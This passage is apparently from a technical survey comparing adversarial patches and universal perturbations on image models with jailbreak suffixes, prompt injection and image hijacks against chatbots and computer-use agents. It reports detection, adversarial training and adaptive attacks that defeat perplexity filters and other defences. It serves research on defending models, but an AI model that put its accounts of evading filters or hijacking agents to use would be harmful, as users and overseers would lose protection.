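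Fluent suffixes cause the same problem for perplexity filters. AutoDAN, a 2023 attack, chooses each word both for its effect on the chatbot and for how well it reads. AdvPrompter trains a separate language model to write suffixes. The resulting text can have the same perplexity as an ordinary request, in which case a filter based on overall perplexity cannot tell the two apart. Checking short windows of text still helps somewhat, since even a fluent suffix may contain a few surprising tokens.

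Natural wording is less of a problem for attention-based detection. Zhong and colleagues tested Rennervate on Neural Exec, an attack whose triggers contain many ordinary words. Rennervate detected all the triggers, but separated them from the rest of the document less precisely than it did with GCG, whose triggers contain more punctuation.

### A running sum of next-token entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for small but persistent rises in the model's uncertainty. Their detector uses next-token entropy, which the chatbot's own probabilities provide at almost no extra cost. It first needs a baseline, and takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the chatbot reads before each user's message. With $\hat\mu_0$ for the median entropy over the system prompt and $\hat\sigma_0$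 for a measure of its spread, the detector standardises the entropy $H_t$ at each token of the user's message:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

The spread is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values than the usual standard deviation. The detector then keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

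The detector raises an alarm when the running sum $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose $h$ is 4 and the standardised entropies of six tokens are 0.5, −1, 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.5. The running sum is then 0.5, 0, 0.8, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.5, so the detector raises the alarm at the sixth token. The sum was last zero at the second token, so the detector estimates that the suffix starts at the third. None of the six entropies is unusual alone, so a detector that looked at one token at a time might miss the change.

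Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five attack methods, including GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter. They added 1,012 benign prompts from a multilingual set of questions and a set of general instructions. They chose these prompts to match the perplexities of three fluent attacks, so overall perplexity separated the two groups no better than chance.

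They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm). On LLaMA-2-7B, the new detector had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version of windowed perplexity. Flagging every prompt would give 0.67 on this test, so the difference is larger than it may seem. Across six models, the new detector scored 0.77 to 0.85 and windowed perplexity scored 0.74 to 0.83. The two nearly tied on Vicuna-7B.

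Of the prompts that the new detector flagged on LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% triggered it inside an adversarial suffix. The other 20.4% were benign prompts, so the detector never triggered early in the harmless part of an attacked prompt. For windowed perplexity, the share inside the suffix was between 17% and 46%, depending on the window. These shares and the F1 scores imply that the new detector caught about 85% of attacks and flagged about 22% of benign prompts. Windowed perplexity flagged about twice as many benign prompts. A false alarm rate of 22% would be far too high for a system that refuses every flagged prompt, although the researchers chose these benign prompts to be difficult.

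The running sum contributed more than the choice of entropy. Detectors that checked single tokens without it had an F1 of 0.73 with surprise and 0.70 with entropy. With the running sum, using each token's surprise instead of entropy raised F1 to 0.87, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because it let them take the baseline from the system prompt.

The advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. Each attack method in turn was left out when setting the threshold and then used to test the detector. The average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, slightly below the 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. F1 fell for both methods partly because each test contained fewer attacks, which makes false alarms count for more. A persistent rise in uncertainty seems to be a useful sign of a fluent suffix, but the best threshold depends on the attack.

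### Attackers who know the detector

Success against existing attacks doesn't show that a detector will stop an adaptive attack, which takes the detector into account. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested two defences on ImageNet with patches of three sizes, placed only in the corners of the image. Accuracy with local gradient smoothing fell from 71–78% when the attack ignored the defence to 3–14% when the attack was adaptive. With digital watermarking, it fell from 45–56% to 5–13%.

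Perplexity filters at first seemed to hold up under this kind of test. Jain and colleagues ran attacks that searched for suffixes with low perplexity that would also produce a harmful answer, but the search couldn't reliably achieve both. Even when only 20% of the suffixes passed the windowed filter, the attack was about as ineffective as using no suffix. They would expect a search on images to meet both goals quickly, and they left open whether better search methods for text would change the result.

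Chen and colleagues later showed that the search had been the problem. With their stronger attack, three chat models protected by a perplexity filter refused none of 50 harmful requests. Three other fixed defences, such as adding a safety reminder to the prompt, left refusal rates of 0% to 2%. In a shorter test on one model, the attack succeeded 8% of the time when it ignored the perplexity filter and 88% when it took the filter into account. Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern for patches. The defences that randomly alter the text kept refusal rates at 62% to 88%, but these figures probably overstate the protection somewhat, because random changes also hinder the attack's search.

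Rennervate has done better so far, but only in its inventors' own tests. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite hidden instructions repeatedly in response to the chatbot's answers. This attack succeeded at least 94% of the time without the defence and at most 19% with it. A gradient-based attack that also tried to mislead the detector succeeded at most 5% of the time. These results are promising, but the gradient-based attack was a version of GCG, and Chen and colleagues' attack did much better without gradients. Near-zero attack success rates had also been reported for most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Alshaalan and Rodrigues didn't test an adaptive attack, and they warn that attackers may look for suffixes that cause smaller changes in entropy.

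### Filling a hole and deleting a sentence

After detecting a patch, a defender has to decide what to put in its place. PAD paints the area black, while Jedi fills it by extending the surrounding image inwards. PatchBlock keeps only the strongest patterns in the suspicious region. None of these methods can recover what was under the patch, though the rest of the picture is often enough for the model.

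Deleting an inserted instruction can restore the original document exactly, but only if the detector finds the instruction's first and last tokens. On test documents from its own dataset, Rennervate's repairs cut the attack success rate on LLaMA3 from 60.8% to 0.2%. Zhong and colleagues also had an automated judge compare the chatbot's answers to repaired documents with its answers to the clean originals. The answers to repaired documents won 43.6% to 46.8% of the time across the five models, where 50% would mean no preference, so little quality was lost.

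Rennervate's repairs were sometimes poor on new tasks. When the user had asked for a grammar correction, the win rate fell to between 1.9% and 16.6%. The attackers had inserted both an instruction and some text for it to act on, and Rennervate often removed the instruction but left part of the text. Win rates rose to only about 20% when the attacks left out this text, because a single missing or leftover token can spoil a grammar correction.

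Removing an attack repairs text better than it repairs an image if the defender knows the attack's exact boundaries, but text leaves less room for error. A defender can remove a few extra pixels around a patch with little harm, while deleting one extra word, such as "not", can change the meaning of a sentence.

Stopping an attack requires less precision than restoring the input. In Jing and colleagues' tests, Jedi covered at least half of a 75-pixel noise patch in only 9.4% of cases, yet it raised Faster R-CNN's score from 52.5 to 94.2. Covering a small part of a patch must often be enough to disrupt it, though Jedi's resizing of the picture may also have helped.

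### False alarms on texture, foreign languages and code

Leaves, gravel and patterned clothing can have as much pixel entropy as a patch. Jing and colleagues blame such backgrounds for Jedi's uneven results. With one printed patch, the object detector YOLOv3 scored 78.8 without a defence and 59.8 with Jedi, so the defence lowered the score more than the patch did. PAD's inventors say it is less sensitive to texture because neighbouring parts of a complicated background still resemble one another. On the clean photographs in their test, both defences barely changed the scores.

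An honest prompt that a language model predicts poorly can cause a false alarm, much as a textured scene can for a patch detector. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the perplexity filter flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed version flagged 9%, with a rate of 16% for one model. Prompts in a foreign language can have even higher perplexity if the model was trained on little text in that language.

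Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this separately on benign prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, windowed perplexity flagged 99% of these prompts. Their own detector flagged 18%, because it looks for a change in the model's uncertainty and a difficult prompt may be equally difficult throughout. They set new thresholds for this test, so it doesn't show what would happen if users' prompts changed after deployment. They also left out Swahili and Finnish because the tokenizer handles them badly, though speakers of such languages may be the most likely to set off false alarms.

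Code could also cause false alarms. File names, error messages and long identifiers are hard to predict, and a prompt that starts with an English question and ends with a block of code changes suddenly in the middle, much like a prompt with a suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report a separate false alarm rate for code.

Even with a low false alarm rate, most of a detector's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose that one document in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction and that a detector matches Rennervate's error rates on LLaMA3, flagging 0.84% of clean documents and missing 0.42% of attacks. Among 100,000 documents, it would find nearly all of the 100 attacks but also flag about 840 clean documents, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false.

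For this reason, Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them, for example having a second model paraphrase them. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested a similar arrangement on 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. They sent a prompt to Llama Guard, a slower safety classifier, only if their detector's score was high enough. This avoided 42% of the calls to Llama Guard but reduced the share of attacks caught from 85% to 82%.

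## Training models against patches and triggers

Adversarial training changes the model itself, whereas detectors inspect the input and certified defences usually run the model on many altered copies of it. The defender attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to answer correctly despite the attacks. The finished model needs no more compute to run than before, but it has no proof of robustness, and generating the attacks adds compute to training. An attack on an image model takes a few gradient steps, while one on a language model can take a long search over tokens, so defenders of language models rely much more on shortcuts.

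### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each input:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. In practice, the defender takes a batch of images, attacks each one with a few gradient steps, and updates the parameters on the attacked images. The defender has to compute new attacks after each update because they depend on the parameters.

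A universal attacker has to use one pattern $v$ for all images, so the maximum moves outside the average:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{v \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\text{loss}(\theta,\, x+v,\, y)\big]$$

Suppose an attacker has two images and two patterns. The first pattern gives the images losses of 3 and 1, and the second gives them 1 and 3. An attacker who can choose a pattern for each image gets an average loss of 3, while a universal attacker, who must use the same pattern on both, gets only 2. The universal attacker can never do better than the per-image attacker, who can also use the same pattern every time. Training against per-image attacks therefore also helps against universal ones, but it prepares the model for a stronger attacker than necessary.

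### Ten stored patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple defence in 2016. They made ten universal perturbations for the classifier VGG-F and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each image with a probability of one half. A new perturbation made for the retrained network changed 76.2% of its answers, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. After a second round with ten new perturbations the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never improved on 76.2%.

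Ten patterns are a small sample of the many different ones that work. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network overfits to patterns that stay fixed while its parameters change. Finding a new universal perturbation for every batch would address this but is far too slow, because it normally takes many images to find a pattern that works on unseen ones.

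### One perturbation for a group of images

Mummadi and colleagues split each batch into groups and compute one perturbation for each group. With 128 images and groups of 64, the defender needs two perturbations per batch. If $\rho_s$ is the average loss under the worst perturbations for groups of size $s$, then

$$\rho_1 \ \ge\ \rho_2 \ \ge\ \rho_4 \ \ge\ \dots \ \ge\ \rho_{\text{universal}}$$

With one image per group, this is ordinary adversarial training. Larger groups bring the training closer to the universal problem without the computation needed to solve it, because a shared perturbation only has to fool the images in its own group. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 189 seconds, the same as ordinary adversarial training, compared with 3,118 seconds for the method with stored patterns.

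When many images share one perturbation, it can have a high average loss while fooling only a few of them, because the loss on each image has no upper limit. Suppose one pattern gives two images losses of 10 and 0.1, and another gives both a loss of 2. The first has the higher average but fools only one image. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image at about 1.6, which gives the second pattern the higher average.

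They measured robustness as the smallest limit on pixel changes at which they could find a universal perturbation that caused a 75% error rate. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the limit was 14.9 on the 8-bit scale. Shared training raised it to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 when they let clean accuracy fall from 93.3% to 90%. On a subset of ImageNet with 200 labels, the limit rose from 8.4 to 15.0 with no loss of clean accuracy, or to 25.6 with a loss of about five points. Perturbations that large are clearly visible.

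*Universal Adversarial Training*, by Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), goes further by keeping a single perturbation throughout training. After each parameter update, the defender improves the perturbation with one gradient step on the current batch, then reuses it for the next. This works because one update changes the network only slightly, so the old perturbation is still a good starting point. The method takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. A faster variant computes both gradients in the same pass and adds almost no computation.

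The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers when no pixel value can change by more than 8.

| Training | Clean images (%) | Universal perturbation (%) | Separate perturbation for each image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, separate attacks | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |

Universal training gives the best accuracy against universal perturbations and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. The variant that needs less compute reached 86.1% under the universal attack. Clean accuracy fell further on the full ImageNet, where AlexNet, an early classifier, dropped from 56.4% to 49.5%, while its accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%.

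The last column shows what this training fails to cover. Mummadi and colleagues offer an explanation, based on experiments in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene. A perturbation made for one picture can both add misleading patterns and weaken real ones, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges will be in each picture. Shared training therefore teaches the network to resist added patterns but protects it less against attacks that weaken real ones.

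### Patches in changing places

A patch attacker also chooses where to put the patch. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) includes this choice in the inner maximum. The training adds patches of 8 by 8 pixels to half of the 32 by 32 images in each batch, and keeps the central 10 by 10 pixels free so that the patch doesn't hide the object. Each image gets its own patch. After every update of the pixel values, the attack tests moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the move that raises the loss most.

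The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The attacked columns are for patches whose place the attacker has optimised.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) | Signs, clean (%) | Signs, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
| Random noise, random place | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Adversarial, one fixed place | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
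| Adversarial, random place | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Adversarial, optimised place | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

The sign classifier trained on patches in one fixed place labelled 97.0% of signs correctly when the attacker put the patch there, but only 14.4% when the patch could go anywhere. When the attacker optimised the patch's position, the classifier did worse than one trained on patches of plain noise.

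Optimising the patch's location isn't always worth the extra computation, however. Trying four moves takes four extra runs of the network for each update of the pixels. When Rao and colleagues gave every method 50 runs per attack, random placement did better on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 64.3% compared with 43.5% for full optimisation. The 64.3% is also higher than any accuracy in the table. On the traffic signs, the best method with 50 runs tried a single random move per step. A defender clearly has to vary the location, but may do better to use the remaining computation for stronger patches.

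None of this training reduced accuracy on clean images by more than half a percentage point. Rao and colleagues suggest that images with a conspicuous patch differ so much from clean images that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with classifying clean ones. Their training also protected against universal patches, as expected from the inequality between the two kinds of attack. In one test on CIFAR-10, accuracy under universal patches rose from 25.2% to 90.9%.

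Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, found that universal training, which keeps a single evolving patch, gave poor protection. On small images with patches covering about 14% of the area, accuracy was 41% when the attacker's search started from random noise, but 9% when the attacker could also use other methods, such as starting from a piece of a real photograph. The network had overfitted to the kind of patch produced by searching from random noise. Accuracy with shared training was only 6%.

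Their own method stores 1,000 patches and improves them during training. For each training image, it picks five at random and takes the one with the highest loss. It improves this patch with five gradient steps, trains the network on the result and moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version. Each patch has its own target label so that they don't all exploit the same weakness. Accuracy under the strongest attack was 53%, and clean accuracy rose from 55% to 59%. When all the patches started as random noise, accuracy under attack dropped to 23%, so variety mattered more than the number of patches.

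### Object detectors and cheaper defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on patches has moved to object detectors, which are harder to protect because each picture contains many objects and a patch can go in many places on each one. Making patches is slow here too. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, needed 49 hours to make one patch for a YOLO detector with the usual method. They argue that patches optimised on the same full dataset converge on the same weaknesses, so a model trained on them keeps its other weaknesses. By optimising on small random samples instead, they made 25 patches in 113 hours, with an average success rate of 60.0%, compared with 66.9% for the single patch.

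Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use no stored patches in *PBCAT*. They put a patch at a random place on each object, divide the patch into smaller squares and keep the half with the largest gradients. This takes one pass through the network and avoids testing many places. They also add a faint perturbation to the whole image. Training on patches alone gave little protection against adversarial clothing, whose pattern covers most of a person. Doubling the patch size made the detector less robust to every attack they tried. They suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the model to learn anything.

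When training included the faint perturbation, a Faster R-CNN detector had an average precision of 60.2% against one kind of adversarial clothing, 29.7 points better than the best earlier defence, and 56.4% against another. The training takes about as much compute as ordinary training because it reuses gradients, as the less compute-intensive variant by Shafahi and colleagues does.

The most recent result on universal perturbations comes from a method that doesn't generate them during training. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) noticed that a universal perturbation lets a few features dominate a network's deeper layers, which lowers the entropy of those layers. They alter clean images to lower this entropy, then train the network to label the altered images correctly. The process takes about 19 minutes on average and uses at most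 5% of the original training data.

| Extra training | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stored perturbations | 22.3 | 47.6 | 0.0 |
| Separate untargeted attacks | 45.5 | 29.5 | −16.8 |
| TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training | 2.2 | 81.6 | −11.0 |
| Low-entropy images | 2.8 | 69.3 | −2 |

The first three rows are averages over six networks. The last is an average over seven, for which the attack success rate was 79.4% before the extra training. TRADES still gives the highest accuracy under attack, but it lowers clean accuracy much more. The defence that uses ten stored perturbations looks better here than it did in 2016, partly because Sun and colleagues gave it the attacker's target label.

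The description of the main experiment also suggests that the retrained networks were tested on perturbations made for the original ones. That would be an easier test than the 2016 one, in which the attacker made a new pattern after training. Other recent training methods, such as the 2026 mask-aware training for PatchCleanser on traffic signs, support a separate defence.

### Why attacks on text slow down training

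The min-max formula is the same for text, with an inserted sequence $\alpha$ in place of $\delta$. The inner maximum is hard to compute because a search for real tokens has to run the model on many candidates at every step.

At the speeds Beyer and colleagues measured, attacking 10,000 training requests once would take 200 days with their six text attacks and 14 hours with their embedding attack. The defender would also have to repeat the attacks as the model changed. Attacking small classifiers takes much less time, especially if one trigger works on many texts.

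### From stored sentences to new triggers

Overfitting to a fixed attack appeared in text before the first adversarial patch. In 2017, Jia and Liang added their distractor sentences to the training data of BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model. Its F1 score on paragraphs with such sentences rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary paragraphs barely changed. They then tested the retrained model on distractors that used a different list of fake answers and came at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. It scored only 39.2, against 34.3 without the extra training. BiDAF seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence, much as the sign classifier learned to handle attacks in one corner of the picture.

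Arockiaraj and colleagues trained a film-review classifier, searched for triggers that would fool it, added these to the start of training reviews and retrained the classifier. They then repeated the process, searching for new triggers each time. After 100 rounds, which took about two hours, the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews with a trigger was 48.8%.

The paper's abstract describes this as a rise from 12% to 48%, but its results table gives a starting point of 3.0%. The 12% matches a different experiment, in which the researchers attacked the original classifier with more natural triggers. The improvement is therefore larger than the abstract suggests, although the classifier was still wrong about half the time.

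Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.9% when every review in the later rounds carried a trigger. When the original reviews stayed in the training data, clean accuracy fell to about 78% and accuracy under attack reached only 32.9%. Arockiaraj and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the triggers made the data more varied. The results fluctuated from round to round, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

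A classifier that resists a trigger such as "vividly thought-provoking captivating" in front of a negative review has learned to discount praise at the start of a text, but real reviews sometimes start with praise. The test also put every trigger at the start, so it can't show whether the classifier would resist the same words elsewhere.

R2D2, a 2024 method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues for training chatbots, keeps a pool of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes. At each training step, it improves some of the suffixes with a few steps of GCG and trains the model to refuse those requests. It also periodically replaces part of the pool. The method is similar to the one Metzen and colleagues used for patches, and it also saves time by not starting each search from scratch. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, one of the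 more robust chat models of the time.

### Training on embeddings and activations

An alternative that takes less computation is to train the model against embedding-space attacks, which need no search for words. Takeru Miyato and colleagues did this with text classifiers in 2016 to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They said they did not intend it as a defence, because an attacker doesn't normally have access to the embeddings.

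Whether it can work as a defence depends on which vectors the attack may use. If an attacker could insert $n$ vectors with any values, the real sequences of $n$ tokens would be among the possibilities:

$$\max_{\text{tokens}} \ \text{loss} \ \le\ \max_{\text{vectors}} \ \text{loss}$$

A model with a low loss under the worst vectors would then also resist every real insertion of that length. A similar argument justifies training on a separate perturbation for each input to stop universal ones. But gradient steps find only some of the bad vectors, and a model that had to resist all of them might have to ignore its input. Defenders therefore limit the size of the shifts. If the limit is smaller than the distance between neighbouring tokens, the training covers no real change of word, and the inequality no longer guarantees that the model resists real insertions.

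Experiments with chatbots suggest that the training helps anyway. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues trained several chat models on shifted embeddings of harmful requests, along with harmless requests to keep the models useful. The models became much more robust to attacks that use real text, including GCG suffixes, although none had appeared in the training. That year, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues instead shifted the activations in a model's intermediate layers. Their models resisted attacks better than R2D2 and needed far less computation to train.

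A possible reason is that very different inputs cause similar changes inside the model. Many successful suffixes push activations away from the refusal direction, and shifting the activations directly can have the same effect without a search for words. Beyer and colleagues found a correlation between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to text attacks, which fits this explanation.

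Judging such training by attacks that search for tokens is still risky, because these attacks often miss inputs that would succeed. Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 relied on special training. One of the three was Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce harmful text.

Image researchers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on randomly placed patches. When they attacked it, its error rate was 16.8% after 50 steps of search and 57.2% after 1,000.

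### Longer, moved and fluent attacks

A defender who trains a model on 20-token suffixes also wants it to resist longer ones. In 2025, Shaopeng Fu and colleagues proved that, for a much simplified transformer, the length of the training suffixes only has to grow with the square root of the attack's length. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffixes must become twice as long. Their experiments with real chat models showed the same tendency, which is useful because short suffixes take less computation to find. For patches, Li and colleagues found that training on larger ones can backfire, since a larger patch hides more of the object, while a longer suffix leaves the request intact.

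Protection carries over to new positions less reliably, as happened with both BiDAF and the sign classifier. Varying the position should be easy in text, since a defender can insert the attack at a random place in each training example, as Rao and colleagues did with patches. But training for chatbots has mostly used suffixes, so a model could learn to resist attacks only at the end of a message.

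R2D2, which trains a model on the gibberish that GCG produces, helped much less against PAIR and TAP than against GCG. In PAIR and TAP, a language model writes and revises the harmful request in ordinary sentences. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a defender may need to train on several kinds of attack at once. The models trained on shifted embeddings also became more robust to PAIR, possibly because that training never linked attacks with strange words.

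## Models that read both images and text

Most comparisons between image and text attacks involve two different models, so a difference in robustness may come from the models instead of the type of input. A vision-language model takes both images and text and answers in text, so an attacker can try to get the same unwanted answer from the same model by either changing pixels or adding words. Most researchers have studied changing pixels. Of 65 studies that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) compare in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 58 attack through images or video.

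### From pixels to a row of vectors

In the most common design, an image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors. A smaller network, the projector, converts these into vectors of the same length as word embeddings. The language model receives them in one sequence with the embeddings of the typed text and processes both in the same way.

An image can give the model vectors that match no word, while typed text is limited to the vectors in the vocabulary. Each step from the pixels to the answer is also a smooth calculation, so an attacker can use the gradient to adjust the pixels. Attacking a model through an image resembles an embedding-space attack, but anyone who can upload a picture can do it.

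But an image can't produce every possible row of vectors. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) wanted an image that would act like a written prompt, such as one stating that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. Earlier researchers had looked for images whose vectors matched those of a prompt, but couldn't get close enough to affect the model much. Bailey and colleagues instead searched for an image that led the model to the same next-token probabilities as the prompt did, across many unrelated instructions.

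In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) made unnoticeable changes to images so that their embeddings matched those of texts, and succeeded every time. They attacked models that place images and texts in a shared space. These models are probably easier to attack because they usually represent a whole image or text by one vector instead of a sequence of vectors.

### The same output through either channel

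In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried to make chat models produce toxic phrases of one to three tokens. Two text attacks, each using up to 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a language model trained to avoid such output. Altered images succeeded every time on four vision-language models, some of them built on Vicuna. The researchers did not tightly limit how much the images could be changed, but small changes were enough.

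These text attacks searched poorly and missed most solutions known to exist, so the gap is weak evidence of how many harmful texts there are. Two other experiments from 2023 gave the text attack 32 tokens, the length their researchers reported for an image. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), the text attack also weakened the safety training of MiniGPT-4, but less than the image did. Bailey and colleagues used the stronger GCG attack on LLaVA, another open model, and it still did worse than images. Their images succeeded more than 80% of the time for each of four goals, including making the model output an exact sentence.

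*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer comparison by attacking Chameleon, which turns an image into 1,024 discrete tokens and so processes both images and text as tokens. The conversion blocks the gradient because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the token unchanged. Rando and colleagues therefore trained a small network to approximate the conversion smoothly and used its gradients to search for adversarial images. One version of the network outputs embeddings, and the other outputs a weighted mixture of tokens.

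The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests. The second column is for attacks made separately for each request, and the third is for a single attack made from ten requests and tested on 80 new ones.

| Attack | Made for each request (%) | Reused on new requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Image, token-mixture shortcut | 71.3 | 53.8 |
| Text, GCG with 20 tokens | 63.8 | 50.0 |

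Rando and colleagues conclude that images work better than text, and estimate that finding an adversarial image takes less than half the computation. But the image figures in the second column were measured with the shortcut still in place. When the real conversion was restored, success fell to 47.5% for the token-mixture images and to zero for the others. The text attack needs no shortcut, so on the model as people would use it, text succeeds 63.8% of the time and images 47.5% at best. The advantage of images on Chameleon seems to come mainly from the continuous channel, and much of it disappears when the attack has to pass through tokens.

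Defences may carry over between text and images better than attacks do. Rando and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a defence trained only on text, by making new attacks against the protected model. Image attacks succeeded at most 3.8% of the time and GCG, a text attack, 10.0%. However, the protected model often produced gibberish, and other attackers later broke Circuit Breakers. A perplexity filter would not have stopped the image attacks, because they lowered the average perplexity of the input, while GCG raised it.

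### Patches on a computer screen

A computer-use agent is a program in which a vision-language model looks at screenshots and chooses clicks, keystrokes or commands. An attacker can get a picture into the screenshot by posting it on a website, without any access to the user's request. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) built images for this purpose that cover about a seventh of the screen. They also limited the change to each pixel, so the screenshot becomes

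$$x' = x + m \odot v, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the picture and 0 elsewhere. The attack is a universal perturbation confined to the area of a patch.

An image made for one request and one screenshot often worked with other requests but never with other screenshots. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each image over 12 requests and 12 screenshots, which took up to 28,000 search steps instead of at most 3,000. These images worked on every new combination of request and screenshot when the model always chose its most probable token. With random sampling, they worked 75% to 90% of the time. When the agent first reached them partway through a task, they worked on only 42% or 67% of new screens, depending on the attacker's goal.

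In these figures, an attack succeeds if the model writes the attacker's program exactly. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also checked what happened afterwards. They ran 600 tests on five agents in isolated environments, combining harmless user requests with pictures meant to trigger unauthorised commands. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of the tests, the agent's software accepted it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the command had its intended effect in 20.3%. One agent produced the text every time but never carried out the attack, while another carried it out in 55.8% of its tests.

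An agent that fails to carry out a command isn't necessarily robust. The attackers could optimise their picture only to produce the text, because no gradient passes through the later steps. A search that tested whole runs might find more effective pictures. Their picture was also sensitive to position, producing the attackers' text in 11 of 12 tests in the position used in training but in none of 96 tests in eight other positions. Brown and colleagues avoided this weakness in their toaster patch by moving it around during the search.

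Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checker that would read the user's request and the agent's next action, but not the screenshot, and block actions that don't fit the request. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's permissions and asking for confirmation before it runs commands that change the system. They didn't test these measures, but both would also apply to instructions hidden in text.

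### Images that fail on the next model

Universal perturbations transfer fairly well between image classifiers, but images made to attack one vision-language model have mostly failed on others. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this transfer with more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. An image optimised on one model made that model comply with many harmful requests but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

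Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image optimised to attack one model partly worked on another only when the two were closely related. When the models started from the same parameters and trained on overlapping data, the image raised a score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the attacked model also made the image less effective. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. For most targets, an image optimised on eight closely related models worked almost as well as a direct attack.

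The contrast with classifiers is partly due to the attacks' different goals. A universal perturbation counts as transferring if it changes the label at all, while an attack on a chatbot must produce a particular kind of answer. This difference can't fully explain the contrast, because Brown and colleagues' patches also transferred, even though each was designed to produce a single chosen label.

*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes an attack that requires access only to the image encoder and worked on several models. It creates harmless-looking images whose encoder outputs resemble those of harmful content. These images may transfer better than Schaeffer and colleagues' because any model trained with that encoder has learned to interpret such outputs, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' images could exploit quirks of one projector and language model.

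### The same function with different internal vectors

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal vectors transfer only if the two models represent information in similar ways. They begin with a network that computes internal vectors $\phi(x)$ and multiplies them by weights $w$. A second network computes the same function with transformed vectors:

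$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) = (Q^{\top}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x))$$

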